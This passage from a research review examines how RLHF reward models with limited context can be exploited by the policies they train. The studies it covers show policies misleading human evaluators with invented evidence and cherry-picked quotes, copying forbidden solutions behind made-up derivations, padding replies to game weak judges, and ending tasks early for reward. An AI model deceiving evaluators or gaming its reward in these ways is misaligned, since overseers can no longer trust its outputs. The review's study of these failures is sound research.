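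*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a policy better at convincing people than at being right. The main task used questions from QuALITY about stories averaging about 5,000 tokens. The policy, built on Llama-2-7B, picked one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. One reward model was trained on human judgments of such arguments, and another on general chat preferences. In a second task, the policy wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

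Human evaluators then judged the results. For the questions, they had the story and three minutes. For the programs, they had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
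| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. When answering the questions, the trained policy cherry-picked passages, invented evidence that people found convincing, and defended wrong answers more consistently than before. This resembles the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues predict, in which a policy gains reward by making its behavior look better than it is.

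In their ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later reviewed the code and found that neither reward model for the questions ever received the story. Each received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, so the score would stay the same if the story were replaced with one in which the other answer was correct. The reward model could judge how plausible an answer sounded and how well the policy argued for it, but it couldn't check either against the story.

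The policy was also missing most of the story, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average story. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and judged that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the cut version. When Fluri and colleagues reran the original setup, the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported. Each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Some of this tendency was present before reinforcement learning, since the model that Wen and colleagues released from that earlier stage already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

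They then fixed the setup by giving both the policy and the reward model the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and requiring the policy to give its reasoning before its answer. This time accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. To test how much the full story mattered, they shortened it again for both models and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

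### What the repair can and can't tell

The two runs with the new model are a fair comparison of having the story with not having it. They can't show whose access mattered, because the repair gave the story to both models at once. A full test needs four runs:

| | Reward model has the story | Reward model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy has the full story | 49% → 72% | No run |
| Policy has a cut story | No run | Little better than guessing |

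Most of the difference between the two runs could come from the policy's cut story, even if the reward model's missing story had no effect. As a rough estimate, suppose 13% of the questions remain answerable after the cut. A policy that gets all of these right and guesses on the rest scores 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 56.5%. Hints in the wording of the answers might add a little, but even a perfect reward probably couldn't take this policy to 72%.

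The top right cell would be the most useful, because there the policy could find the right answer but the reward model couldn't check it. A policy is in the same position when it reads the user's first message but its reward model reads only the last four turns. If accuracy stalled in the top right run while the score rose, the reward model would be at fault. Each run took eight A100 processors about three days, and Fluri and colleagues had a small academic budget.

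They originally suspected that the cuts had caused the reward hacking, so it is surprising that restoring the cuts didn't bring it back. But they counted reward hacking only when the score rose and accuracy fell. Under the looser definition, it is also exploitation when the score rises while accuracy stalls, and the score apparently rose in this run too.

Another possible reason is how the new setup handled quotations. An outside checker marked each quotation as matching the story or not, and the reward model was told to distrust those that didn't match. If the run with the cuts kept this checker, which seems likely, the reward model still had some information about the story, and invented quotations, one of the original policy's most effective ways to raise its reward, would have stopped working. The switch to Llama 3.1 and the requirement to reason first could also have changed the outcome.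 Fluri and colleagues didn't test these changes separately.

The policy that rose to 72% started at 49%, no better than guessing, although it was given the full story. Fluri and colleagues attribute this mostly to limited supervised training beforehand. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the policy learning to use a story it could already understand, or to finish its answer in the required format. In that case, the policy would still have learned something useful from the reward, which it did not do in the original setup.

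Wen and colleagues defended leaving out the story as part of the design. They noted that human judges in earlier work on AI debate hadn't read the full story either, and that people with little time can't check a long text. They also argued that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. Fluri and colleagues answered that the earlier judges had other aids, and that Wen and colleagues' paper had claimed to study standard training without mentioning these choices.

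Fluri and colleagues have the better case on whether the result describes standard training. A reward model meant to imitate a hurried reader would at least receive the text that the reader reads quickly, as Wen and colleagues' own evaluators did. The dispute matters less for the link between a reward model's input and a policy's behavior. A reward model that isn't given the story is context-limited whatever the reason, and the policy trained on it did learn to argue persuasively for wrong answers. That link is uncertain, though, because a policy that can't find the answer might learn to bluff under many rewards.

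Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they trained policies on correctness itself. For a program, this meant passing all its tests (34 on average), not just the two simplest. Correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled people far less often. If the policy's input was still cut in this control, the control is close to the bottom left cell of the table and suggests that the reward was at least part of the problem. However, a reward based on known answers is better than any reward model that has to work out the answer from a story.

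Fluri and colleagues retrained the policy in only one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward model. They didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know how often people would accept wrong answers from the retrained policy. They found that inputs were also cut off in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the limit. Programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the policy toward dense code that people find hard to check.

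### Adding only the missing information

A cleaner comparison changes the reward model's input but not the policy's. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) made this comparison using instructions that a policy can break without leaving evidence.

In one of the two tasks, the policy solves a math problem. Its prompt contains a "math book" of solved problems, including this one, and an instruction not to use the solutions. The reward model receives the prompt and the reply. It penalizes replies in which the policy admits to using the book, but it can't detect when the policy copies the answer and then presents a made-up derivation. In the other task, the policy has to fill in a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about professions.

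The untrained policy, Llama-3.1-8B, already broke the rule. Its accuracy was 18.1 points higher with the solution in the prompt than with an unrelated solution, but it admitted using the book only 1.6 points more often. Ferreira and colleagues then used a reward model to pick the best of several sampled replies. As the number of samples increased from 1 to 16, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. In the pronoun task, stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%.

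They also trained policies with DPO (direct preference optimization), which adjusts a policy directly on pairs of better and worse replies. A reward model created these pairs by ranking the policy's own replies. In seven of eight comparisons, the policy relied on the forbidden information more after training, but its admissions of doing so did not increase to match.

For the repair, the researchers ran each problem again without the forbidden information. If the answer changed, the policy had probably relied on that information, and they added this finding to the reward model's input. The policies then gave misleading explanations less often in both tasks. The policy's prompt stayed the same, which avoids the main confound in the QuALITY repair. This experiment is the most direct evidence in this section that a policy exploits a blind spot less when the reward model gets the missing information.

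This case differs from an omitted first message because the reward model lacked a fact about how the policy reached its answer, and that fact appears nowhere in the text. Restoring an early constraint should be easier, since a developer only has to include the turn that contains it, although the reward model still has to use the constraint.

Developers of models that handle images have made similar repairs. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) describes a reward model that sometimes missed invented details in image descriptions. The next version trained on the same preference data but also received captions of each image, so that it could catch details the captions didn't support.

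In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a reward model the full worked solution to each problem instead of only the final answer, which lets it reject replies that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They explain the benefit using the conditional entropy H(C | T), the uncertainty about whether a reply is truly correct (C) that remains given everything the reward model sees (T). If this entropy is above zero, even the best possible reward model will sometimes be wrong, and adding relevant context can lower it. Their 8-billion-parameter policy matched a 32-billion-parameter version of the same model. However, the method also gave the policy reports on its failed attempts, so this result can't be attributed to the reward model's added context alone.

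### A wider window on a live chatbot

The experiments described so far changed how the context was used, or supplied a missing text or fact. An experiment on Chai, an app where people chat with invented characters, changed the length of the context window. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a chatbot that wrote four candidate replies to each message and used a small reward model based on GPT-2 to choose which one to send. The team randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot and compared the average length of their conversations.

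Widening the reward model's window from the last 128 tokens to the last 256 lengthened conversations by 2.65%, with a stated uncertainty of 1.30 percentage points. Widening it again to 512 had no detectable benefit: the length changed by −0.11%, with an uncertainty of 1.28 points. For comparison, choosing from eight candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by 6.90%, and an artificial one-second delay shortened them by 3.01%.

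An earlier change had a larger effect. Conversation length rose by 14% when the reward model's input went from the last three exchanges to the last 256 tokens. According to the text, the longer input caused this increase, but according to the caption of the accompanying graph, a change in the training labels also contributed, so the 2.65% is the safer estimate.

Conversation length is a poor measure of whether a chatbot keeps to what the user said earlier. In the window test, the reward model learned from labels that counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. If a character forgets the user's name and the user writes back twice to correct it, the reply is still labeled engaging. A reward model with a wider window might detect the mistake, but its labels provide no clear signal to penalize it.

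The 512-token window was also short by the standards of current assistants. It held fewer than 400 words, so the test can't show what a reward model would gain from a message 30 turns back. A model as small as GPT-2 may also have been unable to use the longer input, which would explain the lack of benefit at 512 tokens even if the extra text was useful.

Finally, the chatbot's weights didn't change, so the reward model only selected among replies that the chatbot would have written anyway. Selection alone can still exploit a blind spot, as the math book experiment showed, but only up to a limit. Suppose one sampled reply in ten breaks an early constraint, and the reward model always scores such a reply highest. With four candidates, at least one breaks the constraint 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time, so selection raises the violation rate from 10% to 34% but no higher. Training can raise it further,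 because every update makes violations more common among the next set of candidates.

### What is missing for long conversations

Dou and colleagues found that a reward model that made better use of its context produced somewhat better policies. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a reward model that lacked the story trained a policy that argued well for wrong answers, though the main cause may have been that the policy was missing text too. Irvine and colleagues found that giving the reward model a wider context window slightly improved which replies a chatbot sent. Together with the math book experiment, these results make it likely that what a reward model can take into account affects what a policy learns. But the Reddit posts and QuALITY stories in the first two studies are documents, not long dialogues. Chai's users, in the third, had real conversations, but no one checked whether the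 chatbot kept to anything they had said.

One very small experiment compares rewards with and without the history in multi-turn training. In *History-Aware Cross-Attention Reinforcement*, Kiruluta, Lemos and Burity (2025) trained T5, an older type of language model, on customer-support dialogues. They based the reward on the policy's own attention to important words, either in the current input alone or in the entire history. With the history, coherence rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and the share of turns that stayed on topic rose from 0.78 to 0.81. These gains fit the theory, but the training dialogues had only three turns, so they contained almost no early context. The history version also counted rewards from later turns toward earlier replies, which alone could explain the gains. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) reports better-matched multi-turn runs and little benefit from longer windows,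 but its window sets how many later turns count toward the reward for an earlier decision, not how much history a reward model reads.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training language models, already has what a proper test would need. It includes reinforcement learning on 13,000 conversations that average 6.1 turns. Each conversation comes with a list of conditions, and the policy earns a positive reward only if its reply meets all of them. A judge checks the conditions that a program can't, such as whether the reply respects a preference from several turns earlier. However, *Rufus-Air* doesn't compare this judge with one that lacks the early turns.

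A developer could run that comparison by training a second policy with the early turns removed from the judge's input. The developer would also have to remove the written conditions based on those turns, since they would still reveal the preference to the judge. Given the QuALITY dispute, both policies should see the full conversation throughout. The test conversations should include constraints that make the most attractive reply wrong, because a reward model that misses a harmless detail gives the policy little incentive to change.

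Even if a reward model that sees more of the conversation produces a better policy, the policy could still exploit that reward model in other ways. A policy did so in multi-turn counseling training, even though the reward model received the conversation's history.

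## Do policies learn to repeat, restate and re-ask?

Reinforcement learning can teach a policy to repeat itself, restate what the user has said and ask needless questions. Several experiments show this when the reward favors these habits or doesn't penalize them. There is much weaker evidence that the habits arise because the reward model reads too little of the conversation. In the best-documented case, the reward model received the whole conversation. In the only study that attributed the habits to limited history, the policy couldn't read the missing history either.

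As with a broken early constraint, a reward can discourage a repeated question only if it depends in some way on the turn where the policy first asked it.

### A penalty that compares only neighboring turns

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, trained a chatbot on film subtitles and then let two copies of it talk to each other. Their reward was a formula with three parts, not a learned model. One part favored lines that were unlikely to get a stock reply such as "I have no idea." Another favored replies that fit the previous two turns. The part meant to prevent repetition compared each turn with the same agent's turn just before it:

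r = −log cos(h₁, h₂)

The vectors h₁ and h₂ represent the two turns, and their cosine is close to 1 when the turns are similar. The cosines below are illustrative:

| One agent's successive turns | Cosine between neighbors | Reward per turn |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A (slightly reworded) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A, B, A, B | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.2 | 1.61 |

An agent that makes nearly the same remark every time earns almost nothing. But an agent that alternates between two unrelated lines earns as much as one that keeps saying something new, because the formula never compares a line with its earlier use. The full reward may even have favored this alternation. Half its weight went to how well a reply fit the previous turns, which was measured partly by how likely the reply was given those turns, and a stock answer to a stock question is very likely.

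The trained agents sometimes fell into loops. In the printed example, one agent asks the other's age. The second answers "Twelve. What's your name?" and the first replies "Daniel." The second then asks the first agent's age, and the same three lines repeat with the speakers swapped. Six turns pass before either agent repeats one of its own lines. Li and colleagues attribute such loops to the limited amount of history they considered.

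That explanation combines a limit on the reward model with one on the policy, which also chose each reply from the last two turns alone. If the policy always picks its most likely reply, the same two turns always lead to the same third, so once a pair of turns recurs, the conversation repeats from there. A better reward could have changed which replies were likely, but the policy still couldn't have detected that it was repeating a question from six turns earlier.

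Training conversations were also short, with at most five generated turns, so even a reward that compared each turn with everything the same agent had said before would never have been applied to the printed loop.

The chatbot also looped before reinforcement learning. Two copies of it would exchange "See you later" indefinitely, or take turns accusing each other of not making sense. Reinforcement learning raised the average conversation length from 3.40 turns to 4.48, with a conversation ending once an agent gave a stock reply or repeated itself. But a repeat counted only if two neighboring turns by one agent shared more than 80% of their words, so this measure, like the reward, missed repeats that were further apart. Human judges strongly preferred the trained agents' conversations, but those had five turns each, too few to contain the loop printed in the paper.

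The experiment therefore found a gap in a reward, but it doesn't show that training taught the policy to use it. This could be tested by keeping the reward the same and letting the policy read the full conversation, or by still limiting the policy to two turns and having the reward compare more turns.

### Reciting the conversation to a weak judge

A more recent experiment provides better evidence of exploitation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a policy to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. A judge scored each prediction on how close it was in meaning to the person's real reply and how much of that reply's information it contained. The policy and the judge both started as Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model.

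The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 for a policy that reasoned before replying and about 1.4 for one that didn't, but both policies got worse at the task. The average log-probability they gave to the real replies fell from −3.56 to −10.2 with reasoning and to −4.4 without it. When human annotators compared predictions with the real replies, the untrained model won 36.5% of the time and the two trained policies never won.

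Much of what the policies learned was redundant talk. They reaffirmed details of the conversation for no reason, asked unnecessary clarifying questions and copied recent turns word for word. They also wrote very long replies and put alternative lines in parentheses. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward for length, other tricks appeared.

The two criteria explain much of this. Neither directly penalizes extra material. A person's next remark often refers to something just mentioned, so a reply that repeats the recent turns has a good chance of containing part of that remark. Listing several alternatives in parentheses gives the policy several guesses.

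A short context window probably doesn't explain why the judge used in training rewarded this copying. The conversations averaged seven or eight short turns, and the policies copied the most recent ones, which a short window would drop last. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the researchers didn't use for training, was also harder to fool with the same tricks. If both judges received the same input, the difference must come from how well they judged it.

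This comparison has limits. The researchers give no figures for it, and the policies had spent their whole training finding tricks that worked on the small judge. Some of those tricks would probably fail on any other judge, including an equally weak one, and a policy trained against Claude Opus 4.5 might have found different tricks. The researchers chose the small judge partly because its scores correlated with those of Claude Opus 4.5 at above 0.5 on 100 samples, but that agreement didn't stop the policies from exploiting the small judge.

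Models can also learn to ask needless questions when trained without a judge. Gandhi and colleagues trained another version of the model only to imitate the real replies. In one test conversation, a speaker talked about a runaway cat, and this version asked where the cat had gone, even though the answer was in the previous turn.

### How "Okay" spread through a counseling policy

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the policy acts as a counselor and writes the next reply in a conversation with a patient. In the single-turn run, the reward model, trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists, could read the whole conversation so far.

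Early in training, almost none of the policy's replies opened with "Okay." After 200 steps on this reward alone, about 60% did, measured on 1,000 conversations outside the training data. MindEval is a benchmark in which a language model rates whole counseling conversations from 1 to 6. The policy's MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 late in training, while its score from the reward model rose throughout.

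Most of the decline was in style. The policy's score on the criterion that covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure fell from 3.29 at its peak to 2.52, while its score on clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

Opening a reply with "Okay" becomes a problem when the policy does it several times in a row. In the single-turn run, the earlier counselor replies came from the dataset, not the policy, so the reward model never scored the policy's fifth consecutive "Okay." MindEval's judge reads whole conversations, which last ten turns.

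The policy also recited what patients had said. In one test conversation, when asked about irritation at home, a patient said it "kinda took over." The trained policy replied "Okay," restated the patient's goal for the week and what had set off the irritation, mentioned a family brunch that morning, and then offered three exercises to choose from. The policy could therefore draw on the conversation history, but it used that history to fill space.

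The same researchers trained another policy to write short stories, a task with no earlier conversation for the reward model to miss. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic," whatever the prompt. A reward model that scores one text at a time can't detect a theme repeated across many texts, even if it reads the whole conversation.

### Penalties that follow the policy

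The researchers' remedy, called *Dynalize*, adds a second reader that compares many replies. Every five training steps, a large language model receives 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for flaws in those with positive advantages. If it finds the same flaw on at least two different prompts, it writes a short description of it. A smaller judge then checks every new reply against all the active descriptions, and the reward becomes

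r = r_RM − 0.5 × (number of penalties the reply triggers)

where r_RM is the reward model's score. The system drops a penalty once no sampled reply triggers it.

Suppose two of four replies open with "Okay" and score 1.4, while the other two score 1.0. The average is 1.2, so the "Okay" replies have an advantage of +0.2. A penalty of 0.5 cuts their scores to 0.9 and the average to 0.95. Their advantage is now −0.05, and training begins to remove the habit. If all four replies had opened with "Okay," each would have lost 0.5 and the advantages would not have changed, so the penalty has to be applied while some replies still lack the habit.

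With Dynalize, opening with "Okay" at first spread just as it had in the run without Dynalize, until a penalty that explicitly covered such openings took effect. At step 47, for example, the system added a penalty for filler before a question and listed "Okay, so" as an example. Because the two runs differ only in the reward, this is good evidence that the reward model caused the policy to open this way.

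The penalties also improved whole conversations. The model that wrote them, GLM 5.2, was the main MindEval judge too, which could have biased the comparison, so the researchers had two other models rate the same conversations:

| MindEval judge | Reward model alone, peak | Reward model alone, late in training | With Dynalize, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.59 | 4.05 |
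| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.40 | 4.04 |

Over 90% of the replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone triggered at least one of the 20 penalties discovered in the Dynalize run. The average reply triggered more than four, nearly three times as many as at the start of training. One penalty applies to replies that restate the patient's words for three or more sentences before asking a question, and another to replies that ask two or more questions at once.

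### Showing the reward model the policy's own replies

The multi-turn run, with up to four replies by the policy, tested whether the reward model would give lower scores to repetition once its input included the policy's earlier replies. The researchers thought a series of "Okay" openings in the history might lower the score of the next reply that opened the same way.

Much as before, under the reward model alone, the MindEval score rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing. In the run with Dynalize, the system wrote 13 penalties, several of them for habits already seen in single-turn training, such as stacked questions. One penalty applies to replies that list back what the patient has already shared (the trigger, the physical sensation, the situation, the reaction) before asking a question. The reward model had all of those details in its input and apparently still gave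 higher scores to replies that repeated them.

The researchers do not report how common "Okay" became in this run. None of the 13 penalties targets it, which is weak evidence that the reward model punished the repeated opening after all. The system adds at most one penalty at a time, so it could have missed the habit.

A reward model that reads the earlier replies could still fail to penalize repetition. Repeating a patient's words back is an ordinary counseling technique, and psychologists comparing two replies may often prefer the one that does it. To learn that a fourth recap is worse than the first, the reward model would need examples in which a counselor had already recapped three times, and conversations with human counselors probably contain few of these.

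The run also left few chances for repetition, because each conversation had only four replies by the policy and the first had no earlier reply to repeat. Suppose opening with "Okay" adds 0.2 to a reply's score, and the reward model subtracts 0.25 if one of the policy's earlier replies opened the same way. Opening all four replies with "Okay" then earns 4 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.05 in total, which is still more than never using it. Using "Okay" only once would earn the most, 0.2, but all four replies share one advantage, so training can't directly reward the first "Okay" and penalize the rest. Opening ten replies this way would total −0.25, so longer training conversations might have discouraged the habit with the same reward model.

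The researchers also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new comparisons from the training replies, each pairing a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalty with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000 or so. Its accuracy on test comparisons was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original.

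A policy trained on the new reward model exploited it too, and its MindEval score rose and fell in the same way. The researchers describe the new penalties as mostly different from the old ones, and some are new, such as one for abrupt sign-offs like "Night." Many of the earlier penalties were for padding, so the new comparisons may have made the reward model score short replies too highly. But the new penalties also cover restating the patient's words before a question and asking several questions at once. The correction evidently didn't remove those two preferences, although the comparisons were meant to target them.

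The accuracy figures did not predict this because they were measured on existing replies, while a policy in training keeps producing replies that score higher than those. A reward model that judges 78% of the test comparisons correctly can still misjudge these new replies.

These runs show that giving the reward model the conversation history isn't enough to stop a policy from repeating it. None of them varied how much of the conversation the reward model could read, so they can't show whether a shorter window would have made the repetition worse.

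### When a redundant question costs nothing

Other studies counted redundant requests directly, mostly in agents that query software tools instead of people. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) has the cleanest comparison of rewards. It trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer chemistry questions by calling tools. One version of the reward counted only how many of the required calls the policy made:

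| Reward | Calls per question | Duplicate calls | Ran out of calls without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required calls made | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97% |
| Same, but extra calls lower the score | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0% |

The questions needed 3.15 calls on average. A duplicate could hardly have raised the first score, since the original call already counted. The duplicates seem to have arisen because the first reward favored calling every available tool and didn't penalize calling one twice. Both rewards had access to the full list of calls, so the cause was what the first one counted, not how much it read.

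In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a policy to ask about details missing from shortened software bug reports. One part of the reward measured whether its questions were answerable by checking whether the full report contained the answers. This check did not account for what the policy had already been told, so a question about something in the shortened report passed automatically. For example, if the user had already written that the build fails with exit code 1, "What exit code does the build return?" would get full credit for answerability.

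The researchers report that the policy learns to ask such questions unless the reward includes a separate check for redundancy. That check compares the questions with the shortened report and sets the reward to zero if more than half of them are redundant. This closely fits the account of a context-limited reward, since the information the reward lacks is what makes the question pointless. But the researchers don't say how often the policy re-asked without the check. The habit also began before reinforcement learning, since after supervised training alone the model frequently asked about details already in the report, and most of its early attempts failed the check.

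With the complete reward, the policy asked 3.0 questions per report, and a coding agent that received the answers solved 36.8% of the tasks. GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per report, and the agent solved 35.6% of the tasks with those answers.

In a small simulation, Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo (2026), in *Dialogue Telemetry*, trained an interviewer to collect eight kinds of information about a missing person. They computed a stalling index, which rises when the interviewer keeps returning to a topic and gets little information. In one condition, the interview ended early if the index got too high, as it might with a frustrated witness. An interviewer that received the index as input but lost no reward for a high value failed to learn the task, while one that also lost reward for a high value learned steadily.

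When stalling didn't end the interview, the result reversed, and the interviewer with no penalty did best. A penalty discourages useful returns to a topic as well as wasteful ones. The index also covers only the last three turns, so an interviewer that cycled through four topics would never raise it. Li and colleagues' repetition penalty had the same kind of gap, though this interviewer had little to gain from exploiting it, because its main reward came from completing all eight topics.

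### Training that makes policies ask less

Reinforcement learning often reduces repetition when repeats use up a resource the policy needs. *LiteResearcher* (2026) describes a web research agent that often failed because it kept repeating searches or revisiting pages until its budget ran out. Over 420 training steps, its average reward rose from about 0.42 to 0.70 and the repeated searches declined. The agent couldn't find the answer if it wasted its budget, so rewarding correct answers discouraged repetition with no explicit penalty for it.

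An explicit penalty for each question can work the same way. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a shopping task in which the policy has to work out which item a customer means. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. Raising the chance of a right answer by p raises the expected reward by 2p, so a question increases the expected reward overall only if it raises that chance by more than 5 percentage points. Asking about the same attribute twice doesn't raise the chance at all and still loses 0.1.

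Penalizing each question can also make a policy ask too few. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained simulated clinicians with a penalty for each question and a reward for the final decision. In several runs, the agents ended up asking only one question before deciding, and they missed rare emergencies. Even a model that already gathered information carefully raised its average reward by asking fewer questions, but it did worse on high-risk cases. A variant that encouraged exploration asked too many questions about minor complaints. A policy that asks fewer questions is therefore not necessarily making better use of what it has been told.

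### Habits with other origins, and warnings without measurements

*Critical-State RL* (2026) examined recorded tool use at selected steps and found that 30% of the time, Nemotron-Super-120B, an open model, repeated a call that had already returned a usable result. GPT-4.1 did so 0.61% of the time on the same records. The two models differ in far more than their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap. Training the open model with a label for repeated calls raised its agreement with GPT-4.1 on whether to call a tool or answer from 37% to about 75%.

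Repetition can also come from training. *RAGEN* (2025) found that policies trained on multi-turn games often improved early and then collapsed, apparently because training had reinforced a few locally rewarded templates. Single-turn training may cause repetition too, by concentrating a policy's probability on a few answers. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that such a policy is more likely to give the same answer twice.

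Some common concerns about needless questions are still predictions. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards a question by how much the user's answer changes the policy's next action. The paper warns that a policy could earn this reward with broad prompts such as "Could you tell me more?", which get long answers without the missing detail.

In *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a booking assistant's conversations became shorter after training with a reward that seems to invite over-asking. The assistant got full marks for format only if its output included a clarifying question, and a judge then scored the question's quality. The researchers caution that such a reward could lead to long or repetitive questions, because it has no explicit penalty for unnecessary ones. In their tests, average conversation length fell from 8.12 turns to 5.82, while the share of completed tasks rose from 26% to 46%.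 Conversation length is an indirect measure of over-asking, since a short conversation can still contain a redundant question.

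## Do policies move good behavior to the turns that are scored?

Policies can learn to end a task early when the reward depends mostly on the final turn. Next-turn rewards also tend to produce worse conversations than rewards for the whole conversation. The experiments behind these findings did not test for *front-loading*, in which a policy behaves well in the early turns that earn reward and worse afterward.

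### Looking back and looking forward

A reward model with a short window can miss a constraint from early in the conversation. Including the early turns in its input can fix this.

A reward can also miss how a response affects later turns. Suppose a user asks for a wedding speech without saying whose wedding it is. The policy can write a polished speech full of guesses, or it can ask two questions. A reward model that reads the whole conversation so far may still score the speech higher, because the benefit of asking only appears a turn or two later. The score has to include those later turns to capture that benefit.

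Papers on "multi-turn rewards" usually address the second fault. A policy trained with such a reward could still exploit a reward model that can't read the first message.

### What each scoring rule favors

The four-turn example below is illustrative. The scores are what a careful judge would give each reply, based on the conversation up to that point. In the last column, each turn counts half as much as the one before, and the weights add up to 1.

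| Approach | Scores, turns 1–4 | First turn only | Last turn only | Mean | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a draft at once, then patch the wrong guesses | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Ask first, then write | 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Give vague tips, then a full speech | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

Scoring only the first turn favors drafting the speech immediately, while scoring only the last favors holding it back, even though the user gets little help for three turns. Averaging over the turns favors asking first. A discount factor of 0.5 per turn favors the immediate draft, but a factor of 0.9 favors asking first, by 0.73 to 0.63. The preference switches at a factor of about 0.72.

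These figures assume that the whole conversation earns one score and that training credits every reply with it. More generally, the credit for the reply at turn t can be written as

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where r is the score for each turn and γ is the discount. A next-turn reward sets γ to 0. Even if the reward model scores all four turns, the first reply then earns credit only for its own 0.9 or 0.4. The policy learns to write the draft at once and make the best of what follows, for a mean of 0.60 when 0.75 was possible. Its conversations would start well and get worse, although every turn was scored. A decline over a conversation is therefore not enough to show that the policy has learned which turns count.

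The incentives change again if the policy can decide when the conversation ends. If the scores are averaged, writing the draft and stopping there would earn 0.90, more than any of the full conversations. If they are added up, each extra turn raises the total, so eight mediocre replies at 0.4 each earn 3.2, more than the 3.0 for asking first. If the only reward comes at the end and shrinks by a tenth with each turn after the first, a result worth 0.80 at turn two earns 0.72, more than the 0.69 for a result worth 0.95 at turn four.

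### An agent that declared its task complete

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) reports a case of early ending in an agent that navigated screens instead of talking to a user. A simulator generated screens linked by icons, and the agent had to get from one given screen to another. It could click or declare the task complete.

In one multi-turn run, the average output became much shorter early in training while the reward rose quickly. According to the paper, the agent was choosing "complete" too early or too often instead of learning which clicks led to the target. The paper attributes this to a setup in which the reward came mainly from the final turn and a successful run normally had to end with "complete."

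The researchers fixed this by restricting the agent mostly to clicks. Output length then stayed stable and the reward rose more gradually, which suggests that the shortcut depended on the agent's ability to end the task. Because the fix changed the available actions and not the scoring rule, it doesn't show that scoring the final turn caused the problem. A test of the scoring rule would keep "complete" available and spread the reward over more turns.

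It is also unclear how an early "complete" earned any reward. The paper describes the multi-turn reward as 1 for reaching the target screen and 0 otherwise, so stopping on the wrong screen should earn nothing. But an appendix gives a different, four-part formula. Under that formula, "complete" automatically gets full marks for click position, and it gets full marks for its explanation if the explanation mentions the target page. If the faulty run used something like this formula, the agent was collecting points that the designers meant for correct clicks. In that case, the reward was flawed in how it scored the final action, as well as in which turn it scored.

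In the main results, the multi-turn agent reached the target on 53% of first attempts on two-step routes, compared with 60% for an agent trained on single steps. The multi-turn agent did better on seven-step routes, but both agents nearly always failed (2.9% against 0.8%).

### When the simulated user is too predictable

Scoring later turns during training requires user replies, which usually come from another language model playing the user. The policy can then exploit this simulated user as well as the reward model.

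In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to handle requests such as changing an order or booking a trip. The agent talks to a simulated user and edits a database. The training system counts the attempt as a success only if the final database matches the correct version.

The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions of a simulated user, both played by DeepSeek-V3.2. The versions differed in temperature, which controls how varied a language model's output is. The user's replies were predictable at 0.1 and more varied at 1.0. The model trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards and improved faster.

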